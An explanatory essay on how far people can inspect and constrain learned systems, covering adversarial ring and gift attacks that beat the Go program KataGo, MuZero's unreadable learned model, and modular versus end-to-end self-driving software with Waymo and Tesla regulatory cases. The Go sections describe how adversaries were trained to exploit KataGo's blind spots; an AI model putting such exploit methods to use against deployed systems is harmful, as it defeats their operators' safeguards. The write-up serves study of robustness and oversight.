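A ring of eight stones around one empty point has 13 liberties, 12 outside and 1 inside. A program that added up the liberties of each stone would get 16, because it would count the middle point four times. An engineer could find this bug with a single test, fix it, and prove that the corrected code is right for a group of any shape. The count also has a definite meaning. If it is 1, the opponent can capture the group on the next move, unless the rule against repeating a position forbids it.

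This guarantee covers only the liberty counts, not how the program uses them. AlphaGo's network multiplied the counts by learned weights, as it did all its other inputs, and nothing in the program forced it to save a group with one liberty.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) discovered that strong Go networks misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. They trained an opponent, or *adversary*, against KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and trains much as AlphaZero does. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network, but had no access to the weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

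The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo evaluated 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of games. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it is not a strong Go player.

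KataGo's estimated win probability gave almost no warning of the capture. In a typical game it stayed above 99% for most of the game, then dropped suddenly, often just one move before the capture. This estimate is the most obvious thing to inspect in such a program, and it failed together with the play because both depend on the same network. The printed line of play didn't help either, since the search relied on that network to decide which replies to explore.

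People can exploit the weakness too. An expert player on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

A correct liberty count in the input might not have prevented these losses. A group with one liberty left often can't be saved, so a player has to judge many moves earlier whether the ring will run out of liberties before the stones around it do. The exact count would help with that judgement, but the network would still have to learn to make it.

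### Supplying a fact and enforcing a rule

KataGo did have some hand-made inputs, including one that marks stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. Wang and colleagues credit its improvements with protecting it from some weaknesses of earlier Go networks. But the hand-made inputs did not make it safe against new attacks, one of which involved a rule that its inputs covered directly.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports a "gift attack" on KataGo. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then recapture one. The *superko* rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position, makes the recapture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking every move the rule currently forbids. But the input would mark the recapture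 only once it was already illegal. The network had to predict the ban before KataGo gave up the stones, and it failed to do so. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo evaluated 512 positions per move, well above the number it needs for superhuman play.

A hard-coded rule worked much better against another weakness. Wang and colleagues' first adversary had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

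The rule made the system slightly weaker. The protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one without search and 461 of 1,000 with it, a loss of about 30 Elo points. The rule also covered only the failure that the researchers already had in mind. When they repeated their training against the protected version, they found the ring attack.

No equally simple rule stops the ring attack, because no single move that a rule could forbid causes the loss. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the training games in December 2022. This stopped the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones that won again. They also tried a more thorough version of this training, with nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat the attacker.

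| Defence | Attack | Positions the defender evaluated per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on more such positions, May 2024 network | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
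| Same network | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute. All the successful attacks on the nine-round defender used rings. The rings varied in size and in the stones inside them, which makes little difference to a human defender. More search reduced the losses, and training made attacks harder to find, but the defender did not learn a concept of a ring that covered the next variation.

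Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which does not process the board through small local windows in the same way, but ring attacks beat it too. They think the likely cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that play the same way, so it can learn a way of assessing groups that works until a ring appears.

KataGo failed even though it had hand-made inputs, so this evidence doesn't prove that removing such inputs caused the failure. Wang and colleagues also cite another team's attack, which won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move. Of the defences tried on KataGo, only the passing rule completely stopped the attack it targeted, and it was the only one that KataGo could not learn to ignore.

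### MuZero: removing the rules from the search

AlphaZero's search can only work where someone has written an exact simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wanted a method for fields such as robotics and industrial control, where nobody has one. MuZero replaces the simulator with three learned functions:

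s_0 = h(recent observations)

r_k, s_k = g(s_(k−1), a_k)

p_k, v_k = f(s_k)

The representation function h turns the program's observations, such as recent board positions, into a large array of numbers called a *hidden state*. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move a_k, and produces the expected reward r_k and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities p_k and a value v_k. The search is much the same as AlphaZero's, except that each node of the tree holds a hidden state instead of a board. Together, h, g and f form a learned world model and a means of evaluating the states it predicts.

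All three functions train together. The program takes a stretch of a game it has played, starts from one position, feeds the moves that actually followed into g, and compares the predictions with what happened. The quantity it tries to reduce is

loss = Σ [ℓ_r(u_k, r_k) + ℓ_v(z_k, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_k, p_k)] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5 moves ahead. The three ℓ terms measure how far the predicted reward is from the actual reward u_k, the predicted value from the result z_k, and the move probabilities that f predicts from the probabilities π_k that the search produced. In board games, z_k is the final result of the game. The last term discourages large weights.

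No term in the training loss compares the hidden state s_k with the position that arose after k moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way so that the hidden state could leave out anything irrelevant to choosing moves. They describe the program as free to invent its own rules, as long as planning with them works well.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Its learned model still worked well in Go searches of 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than those in training. Removing the rules therefore did not measurably reduce capability in board games, but it brought little benefit there either. It helped more in Atari video games. Across 57 of them, MuZero's median score was about 20 times a human tester's, and it beat the previous best program in 42. Longer searches helped less in Atari than in Go,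 which the researchers tentatively attribute to a less accurate model.

### What became of the three uses of the rules

AlphaZero's search used the written rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves at every node, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced the next position with the output of g. It still receives the list of legal moves for the real position at the top of the tree, so it cannot choose an illegal move. Deeper in the tree it has no such list and relies on the network to give illegal moves a negligible probability. The network learns this quickly because illegal moves never occur in its training games. MuZero also has no signal that an imagined game has ended, so the search can continue past the end, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

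A simple game like noughts and crosses can show what this means. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left. X has squares 1 and 2, O has 4 and 5, and it is X's turn. X can win immediately by playing 3, or block O's row by playing 6. The values below are from X's point of view, and those for MuZero are invented.

| Imagined moves | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search |
|---|---|---|
| X on 3 | The rules show that X has won: +1, stop | The network estimates +0.9 |
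| X on 3, then O on 6 | Never examined, because the game is over | The network estimates −0.5 |
| X on 6 | The network estimates +0.3 | The network estimates +0.3 |
| X on 6, then O on 6 | Ruled out, because the square is full | Possible if the network gives it enough probability |

In AlphaZero's search, the winning move averages +1 however often the search tries it. In MuZero's, its average after the first two lines is (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2, below the blocking move's 0.3. A search that stopped there could favour the block over an immediate win because of a move that O could never make. A well-trained MuZero would avoid this mistake by giving both positions on the first branch a value near +1. But that depends on training, whereas the rules in AlphaZero's search exclude the error for every position.

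A person can still check the moves in MuZero's tree because they keep their names. Anyone with a rulebook can replay "X on 3, then O on 6" and see that the line is impossible. The −0.5 is harder to check because the network calculated it from a hidden state, and nobody can tell from those numbers whether they stand for three crosses in a row, a slightly different board, or no possible board at all. AlphaZero's simulator passed a board to the network at every node, but MuZero keeps that module interface only at the top of the tree. The fields for which Schrittwieser and colleagues designed the method may also lack a simulator for replaying the moves.

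The change also removes a way to constrain the search. In AlphaZero, a programmer could add code to discard any plan that passes through a certain kind of position. In MuZero, the programmer can still forbid moves in the real position, but can't filter plans by later positions because the search doesn't generate those positions.

### Can people read the learned model?

MuZero's model is less general than a simulator, even for predicting value. Jinke He and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that it is unreliable for evaluating ways of playing that differ from those in its training. This affects MuZero itself less, because its own move probabilities steer the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate. But an overseer who wants to know what would happen if the agent did something unusual would be using the model where it is least accurate.

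One way to make hidden states readable is to train a *decoder*, a further network d that turns a hidden state back into an observation. An extra term in the training loss compares d(s_k) with what the program observed k moves later. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) uses this method to study the states MuZero predicts during its search, following earlier work that visualised the hidden states. In Go, the decoder would output a picture of the predicted board, which a person or a rule-checking program could inspect. The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, include such a decoder as a standard part of their world model.

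Schrittwieser and colleagues had argued against reconstruction, since it uses most of a model's capacity on potentially irrelevant detail, and earlier methods that used it did poorly on Atari. The direct evidence on MuZero is more encouraging. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports rerunning some of its experiments with a reconstruction term added. Performance was "relatively unchanged", and the model became more faithful to the environment. If this holds more widely, adding the inspection point requires little more than the extra computation for the decoder. But these were only some of one study's experiments, and they do not show that a robot with several cameras could add reconstruction with as little extra computation or effect on performance.

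A decoded picture also has to be accurate in the places that matter. On a Go board with 361 points, a decoder that gets one point wrong is 99.7% accurate, but that one stone may determine whether a group has one liberty or has just escaped. MuZero's Atari images measure 96 × 96 pixels, so a decoder could omit a ball of 2 × 2 pixels, 0.04% of the picture, with almost no increase in average error. Even a perfect picture shows only what the decoder recovers from the hidden state. The search never uses the picture, and the predicted value may depend on other information in that state.

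EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, trains its model to match real observations without producing a picture. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes an added loss term that penalises the squared difference between the hidden state the model predicts and the one computed from the real next observation. People cannot read either state, but a program could calculate the same difference after every real move and raise an alarm when it grew. This would reveal errors in the model's prediction of the step just taken, but not in its predictions of imagined steps the agent never took.

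## Self-driving software: removing the interfaces between modules

No program can compute exactly what traffic will do next, so engineers divided driving into parts that they could build and test separately. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, divide driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The *modular stack* has a separate program for each: localisation, perception, prediction and planning. A control program then turns the plan into steering and braking.

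Developers have long used neural networks for much of what these modules do. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, who runs the driving-software company Wayve, says the older systems used deep learning for perception, and perhaps for every component, but had many hand-made interfaces between components. Tesla and Wayve have since built systems without those interfaces, while Waymo has kept a version of them.

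### What crosses each interface

The perception module passes the planner a list of objects. In Autoware, which is open-source self-driving software, each entry includes the object's shape and its class, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Engineers can test perception alone by comparing the list with objects that people have marked in recorded video and counting the pedestrians it missed. People also decide what information the list can contain. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, has a category for vehicles with an open door. Without that category, a planner that reads only the list could not distinguish a parked car from one whose driver is getting out.

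The prediction module adds a future path for each object. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025) built a modular system whose prediction network forecasts the movements of the car and its seven nearest neighbours over eight seconds. Engineers can test such forecasts by measuring how far the predicted positions are from the recorded ones.

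Planning passes on a trajectory, a series of positions and speeds for the car to follow. The nuPlan benchmark tests planners separately from perception by supplying the objects and the map, then scoring collisions, rule-breaking, progress and comfort. Engineers can also set limits here. Atasever and colleagues' planner searches for the cheapest trajectory that satisfies

−δ_max ≤ δ ≤ δ_max, a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max, v ≤ v_max + 0.5

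where δ is the steering angle, a the acceleration and v the speed. Collisions are not forbidden in the same way. They add to the cost of a trajectory, so the planner can weigh them against other costs, and it treats a red light as one more obstacle. In simulation the system completed 89.8% of its routes on average, but its multiplier for infractions was 0.20, where 1 means none. This was the worst of the eight planners tested, so having constraint points did not make the system safe.

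The control module sends throttle, brake and steering commands to the vehicle. Autoware.Auto's *vehicle interface design* includes a "safety state machine" that checks these commands before they reach the vehicle, and an early draft from the Autoware Foundation lets an emergency command override the normal one. An end-to-end model also has to produce commands, so developers can still check or override them at this point even if they remove the earlier interfaces between modules.

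### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 18 m ahead. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 10² / (2 × 4) = 12.5 m to stop, so it has enough room. It hits the pedestrian anyway. A modular stack's log contains a message from each module:

| Module | Correct message | A fault that would explain the collision |
|---|---|---|
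| Perception | Pedestrian 18 m ahead, 2 m to the right of the car's path, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s | No pedestrian listed until 8 m away |
| Prediction | Pedestrian reaches the middle of the path in 1.3 seconds | Pedestrian waits beside the van |
| Planning | Brake at 4 m/s² and stop after 12.5 m | Continue at 10 m/s |
| Control | Enough brake pressure for 4 m/s² | Enough for only 2 m/s², which needs 25 m |

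An engineer reads the messages between modules in order and looks for the first wrong one. If the forecast wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would wait beside the van, the engineer can replace it with the correct forecast and run the planner again on the same recording. If the planner now brakes, the forecast was the cause, and the scene becomes a permanent test for the prediction module. Some faults may not trace to a single module. The predictor might estimate a 30% chance that the pedestrian will cross, and the planner might accept that risk, with each module working as its engineers intended.

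The log of a purely end-to-end network contains the camera video and a command to continue at 10 m/s. The network may have failed to pick out the pedestrian against the van, predicted that the pedestrian would wait, or learned to brake too late. An engineer cannot tell from the log which of these happened, and they may not be separate steps inside the network. The engineer can test a guess by editing the video. If the car brakes when the pedestrian's coat is made brighter, for example, the problem is probably visual. But fixing it still requires retraining the network, which may change how it drives in other situations.

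In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran a version of the replacement test on UniAD, a research model from 2023. UniAD is trained as one system but still outputs objects, forecasts and a map of the drivable road. Look kept all of this unchanged and replaced only the learned planner, testing sixteen textbook planners in its place. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives and inserts extra cars.

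UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remained unknown. Look did not run the planners on the simulator's true object positions, which could have shown the cause in some of these cases. The readable interface made it possible to locate the fault in 17% of the crashes, which is useful but falls far short of the clean diagnosis in the table.

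### Tesla's version 12

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software used hand-written control code until version 12, which Elon Musk demonstrated in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, quotes Musk as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had "basically none of that". Version 12 had no explicit code for slowing at speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists. During the demonstration the car nearly ran a red light, and Musk had to intervene. An engineer could have searched version 11 for the code that handled traffic lights, but the main remedy in version 12 was more and better training data.

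Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, made the case for this design in October 2025 in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025). He argues first that engineers cannot write down what people want from a driver. Braking late is uncomfortable and braking early is slow, and the right balance changes with speed and situation. In one example, a Tesla avoids a large puddle by briefly using the empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through a puddle and another to entering the oncoming lane. In another example, the car waits for the last of a group of chickens to cross, though there is no risk of a collision.

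Elluswamy also calls the interface between perception and planning ill-defined. It can lose critical information, and engineers struggle to pass uncertainty through it. A single network has the practical advantage of a predictable run time, which code with many branches may lack.

The third argument is about training. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy wrote that gradients "flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". Gradients are the error signals that a training program uses to adjust each weight. If the network brakes too late for a pedestrian in training, the correction reaches both the layers that process the image and those that choose the braking. In a traditional stack, the correction stops at the hand-made interface, and the perception module learns only to match labels made by people.

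Only the complaint about interfaces is an argument against a readable list of objects. A learned planner can pick up human preferences while still working from such a list. Autoware's *Planning* describes a learned planner that replaces the rule-based modules, takes the tracked objects as input and produces the same outputs as before. Gradients can also pass through several parts, as they do in Waymo's system.

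Elluswamy conceded that explicit modules were easier to debug. In the written version, which qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he conceded only that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug "in the beginning".

Tesla has built other tools to make up for this. It can prompt the same network to output traffic lights, signs, road boundaries and the space that objects occupy around the car, or to explain a decision in ordinary language. It also tests newer networks on replays of old failures. In one, an earlier network had driven rather close to a pedestrian. Given the same scene, a newer network starts to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerges from behind a parked car. Such tests check the behaviour of the whole system, and a regulator could in principle ask for them. But once the new network steers differently from the recording, another learned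 model has to generate what the cameras would have seen, so the test is only as reliable as that model.

### Do the readable outputs drive the car?

In a modular stack, the planner gets information about a pedestrian only from the list of detected objects. If an engineer deletes the pedestrian from that list, the car drives on as if no one were there. An end-to-end network may instead produce the list as an extra output that no later part uses. Deleting the pedestrian would then change what the engineer sees on the screen but not how the car drives. The decoded pictures in MuZero are similar, because its search never uses them.

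Elluswamy describes Tesla's outputs as this second kind. Only the control actions matter in the car, and the other outputs are "auxiliary", though learning to produce them can help the network learn to drive. These auxiliary outputs are therefore evidence about what the network has picked up from its cameras. If the pedestrian is missing from these outputs, that suggests a visual fault, although the part that produces the output may be wrong. If the pedestrian is present, the engineer still does not know whether the network took the pedestrian into account when deciding whether to brake.

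The same applies to spoken explanations. Elluswamy says that the network can reason in words before it acts when necessary, but that doing so every time would take too long. So the explanation is usually not part of how the network produces the action.

UniAD can detect an obstacle correctly and still hit it. Its planner works mainly from the other modules' internal features, and a final step pushes the path away from areas that UniAD predicts other vehicles will occupy. In one of Look's scenarios, a car stood still 20 m ahead. UniAD detected it, and the textbook planner used that detection to pass on the left, but UniAD's own planner drove on and hit the car after four seconds. Anyone watching the list of objects would have seen the stationary car and wrongly expected UniAD to avoid it.

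Some of UniAD's readable modules may not be needed for driving. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports that removing selected modules can save computation while preserving driving performance in a version of UniAD whose mapping, tracking and occupancy modules connect directly to the planner. If developers can delete a forecast without affecting how the car drives, that forecast probably wasn't the reason the car drove as it did.

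UniAD is also typical in having such outputs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that many systems called end-to-end keep object lists, maps of occupied space or safety filters, and differ from older stacks mainly in training everything towards the final plan. An overseer therefore learns little from the label "end-to-end" and has to find out which of these structures the planner depends on.

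### Waymo keeps the list alongside

The parts of Waymo's driving software exchange embeddings, but its model also outputs a readable list of objects, their attributes and road elements. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that the list alone would not be enough because driving has "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the list makes very large simulations practical and provides a checkable signal for training and evaluation.

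Dolgov also discussed almost the same scene as the one above, in which an object appears from behind a parked car and "milliseconds really matter". A fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data handles such cases. Another component, the *world decoder*, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. An engineer who knows what was in a scene can check whether the fast component found every object. Waymo therefore keeps something like the first three rows of the table for the pedestrian, but a correct row no longer proves that the decoder used it.

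Waymo's main answer to this problem, described in its August 2026 post, is an independent onboard layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer blocks paths that violate a limit or risk a collision. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop", but also says that it is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

### What can such a layer guarantee?

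A simple check of a trajectory might require

|p(t) − o_i(t)| ≥ d for every listed object i and every time t

where p(t) is the car's planned position, o_i(t) is the forecast position of object i, and d is a safe distance. A short program can evaluate this exactly. If it passes, the car will keep its distance from every listed object, provided that the objects move as forecast and the car follows the plan. The check gives no protection from a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

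Checking a plan against forecasts also works less well when the forecasts are wrong. Look's textbook planners compared each planned position with UniAD's forecasts. The best of them hit standing cars in 13 of 80 scenarios, while UniAD's own planner hit them in 31. The textbook planner had no advantage when cars steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the turn.

Traffic law is harder to reduce to a formula. A program can compare a speed with a limit, but it needs a learned model to recognise that a row of cones closes a lane or that a police officer is holding back traffic. The layer can make violations of rules like these rarer, and engineers can measure by how much, but they cannot prove that it will catch every one.

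It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo's 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, the component that generates the trajectories. If the layer relies on those signals, a single misunderstanding of a scene could cause the system to generate a bad path and then approve it. Neither post gives the layer's error rate. Other developers are at an earlier stage. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes a planned selector that checks candidate trajectories and picks one, but the selector does not run yet in version 2.0.0.

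### Closed lanes on the freeway

In November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into places the layer should have kept them out of. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In the same week, another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

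The department's statement gives no technical cause, but a path into a closed lane can satisfy every physical limit, because the road surface continues and the nearest worker may be far away. The path is wrong only because the lane is closed. The layer was supposed to enforce that rule and failed, either because it did not recognise the closure or because it recognised it and let the car through.

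Waymo cars had already entered construction zones on 18 May, after which the department imposed restrictions and Waymo took corrective action. Engineers could have worked out which closures a correction to a written rule covered, but they have to test a learned component on a sample of closures and hope that the sample is wide enough. The repeat in November suggests that it was not. The department had no construction-zone rule that it could order Waymo to change, so it imposed a much coarser restriction, banning a whole class of road.

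### What the companies' claims can settle

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues that a single network from sensors to steering cannot meet the company's safety standard for a fleet the size of Waymo's. His claim carries some weight because Waymo tried such networks, but he gave no measurements. Axios also notes that the industry standards Waymo wants favour a company with its long head start.

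Wayve takes nearly the opposite view. Kendall considers it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be "strictly interpretable", with a line of code or other single cause behind each outcome, and thinks newer tools for studying networks have answered much of the old complaint about interpretability. Kendall also thinks that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one can combine the weaknesses of both or just add cost. Yet Kendall says that more data alone will not remove hallucinations and that the architecture has to be functionally safe. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could not find out what this sub-system does, so Wayve may be closer to Waymo than its arguments suggest.

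The companies' safety figures do not settle the matter. Waymo reported in December 2025 that over more than 100 million driverless miles it had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) compares Full Self-Driving with manual driving. In customers' cars a person supervises the system, and any crash that person prevents, as Musk may have done at the red light, is missing from the statistics. Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel to prevent crashes. The two companies also drive on different roads, and Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps where Tesla relies on cameras. Even a perfectly matched comparison of crash rates would measure the combined effect of all these differences, including the interface.

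### Controlled comparisons

Simulation lets researchers change one part at a time. *Bench2Drive-Plan* compared PLUTO, a planner that normally receives exact data about objects and lanes, with VAD, a camera-based model whose planner receives learned features. The study then swapped the inputs. The score, out of 100, combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions.

| Planner | Exact, readable scene data | Learned camera features |
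|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 64.74 | 61.37 |
| VAD | 48.76 | 44.31 |

Changing the planner made a difference of about 16 points, compared with three to four for changing the input. Smaller design choices also mattered more than the interface. Three changes raised VAD's score from 44.31 to 56.38: predicting positions instead of displacements, giving the planning error more weight in training, and ignoring uncertain objects. But a readable interface probably reduces performance more than the table suggests, because a real car's list contains errors and the simulator's did not. Two camera-based models in the same benchmark, HiP-AD and SimLingo, scored above 85, far ahead of any planner that received perfect data. They also had different designs and training, so their lead cannot be attributed to the lack of a list.

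The same researchers tested Elluswamy's claim that interfaces lose critical information, though they did not frame it that way. They gave five planners a front-camera image in addition to the exact scene data. In the simulator, four of the five did slightly worse. On NAVSIM, a benchmark with real images, three improved. PLUTO, the strongest planner, rose only from 87.88 to 89.49, while a much weaker one rose from 64.14 to 71.02. Real scenes seem to contain useful information that the scene data leaves out. A better way of adding the image might have produced larger gains.

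Giving a planner less information can improve its driving. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the perception features before they reached the planner made driving in simulation substantially more robust. The compression does not improve oversight, because people cannot read the compressed features.

Look's experiment also compared the planners' performance. The best textbook planner raised UniAD's score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, and nine of the sixteen textbook planners beat the learned one, so in this case restoring a hand-written component and a working interface improved performance. The other seven did worse, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM's scoring also ignores the direction of traffic, so a planner that swerves into the oncoming lane is penalized only if it hits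 something.

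## Driving rules that a regulator could find and switch off

Regulators rarely see the messages between a car's software modules, but they can press a manufacturer to remove a written rule that causes behaviour they object to. In January 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, met Tesla to discuss a function that let cars roll through some stop signs. Ten days after the first meeting, Tesla decided to recall the cars and disable the function.

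### Seven conditions and one switch

At an all-way stop, drivers on every road into the junction have to stop. In October 2020 Tesla gave early users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) a release that could pass through such junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping first. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this "rolling stop" only if seven conditions held:

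1. The function was on in the FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. The car had a good enough view as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. A single 35 mph road ruled out a rolling stop, however empty the junction looked. Conditions 4 and 5 gave less protection because they depended on what the software detected. If the software missed a cyclist, condition 5 was still met, and the car could roll towards the cyclist at 5 mph.

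The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla disabled the function through an over-the-air update, starting with release 2021.44.30.15. The detector's mistakes then mattered less because the car had to stop whether or not it had detected a cyclist, though it still had to recognise the stop sign.

Oversight was slow even with a written rule. The function had been in cars for almost 15 months before the first meeting that Tesla's report mentions, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. But once Tesla and the regulator met, they could discuss a definite list of conditions, and Tesla could state exactly where the remedy would change how the car drove.

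### Training a car to stop

Version 12 of FSD had no code for stop signs. During the August 2023 demonstration that Kothari describes, the car slowed at one stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who was in the car with Elon Musk, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the car to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

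If the 0.5% figure is right, it explains why the car needed special training. Version 12 learned by imitating human drivers, and of 10,000 randomly chosen recordings of drivers at stop signs, only 50 would show a full stop. To make full stops half of the training data, Tesla would have to count each of those 50 recordings 199 times. To make them 99%, it would have to count each about 19,700 times or discard nearly all the other recordings.

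Musk did not explain which method Tesla used. Any of them could teach the network the wrong behavior, because the few full stops people make are not spread randomly across junctions. People probably stop completely more often when another car is coming, so a network could learn to stop for the other car instead of the sign.

| | Rolling stop, 2022 | Stop signs in version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| What Tesla specified | One named function, disabled from a numbered release | More training towards full stops |
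| How someone could confirm it | Read the code, or drive to a few junctions that meet all seven conditions | Count full stops at a large and varied sample of signs |
| What else might change | Nothing outside junctions that meet the seven conditions | Possibly any driving behaviour, because the training adjusts shared weights |

Counting stops can only put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a car stops correctly at n randomly chosen signs. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that satisfies

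(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 perfect stops, the car might still run three signs in every thousand. The sample also has to include the awkward cases, such as a sign half hidden by a tree.

Version 12 was still in testing when it rolled through a stop sign in 2023, so the incident is poor evidence about Tesla's current software. It does show that training a car to stop doesn't guarantee that it will, which was much less of a problem with a function that Tesla could switch off.

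### Investigating red lights

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.88 million Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In the most common types, a car with FSD on entered a junction against a red light or moved into a lane of oncoming traffic. FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene.

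Several of the cars had run the red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there, but did not explain how. Correcting a written traffic-light rule would apply the change at every junction where the software used that rule, but a fix for Joppa might depend on details of that junction, and someone would have to test other junctions to see whether it worked there too.

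The comparison with the rolling stop is not quite fair, because Tesla designed cars to roll through stop signs, whereas nobody intended them to run red lights. Version 11, which had hand-written control code, could also have run a red light if its cameras misread the signal. NHTSA would have had to investigate that too, but an engineer could have checked what colour the software had detected and then which code should have stopped the car.

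NHTSA still asks for this kind of account. It had 80 reports when it wrote to Tesla on 3 December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). For every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. The timeline should include how the system classified the traffic light, whether this classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what movement the system planned. NHTSA also wants Tesla to explain the causes and describe every related software change.

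These questions assume that perception and planning are separate steps. Tesla can probably supply something for each, because its network can output detected traffic lights as well as control actions. But the traffic-light output is only auxiliary, so a regulator could not use a log that correctly shows a red light to explain why the car drove on.

Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), from January, states that Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week. Most of this work was searching complaints for relevant cases, and Tesla was answering two other large NHTSA requests at the same time. The delay is therefore not evidence that the network is hard to explain.

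In February NHTSA gave Tesla more time to convert vehicle logs and video into readable files, and in March it moved the deadline for Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April. Later in March, it let Tesla answer the request for crash timelines in stages. Tesla would first send "agreed upon data", then written accounts of crashes for which it had no such data. By 17 April it would also explain some of the agreed data in writing, but only "if deemed necessary". The memo does not define the agreed data, so NHTSA may have accepted less than the full timeline its letter requested.

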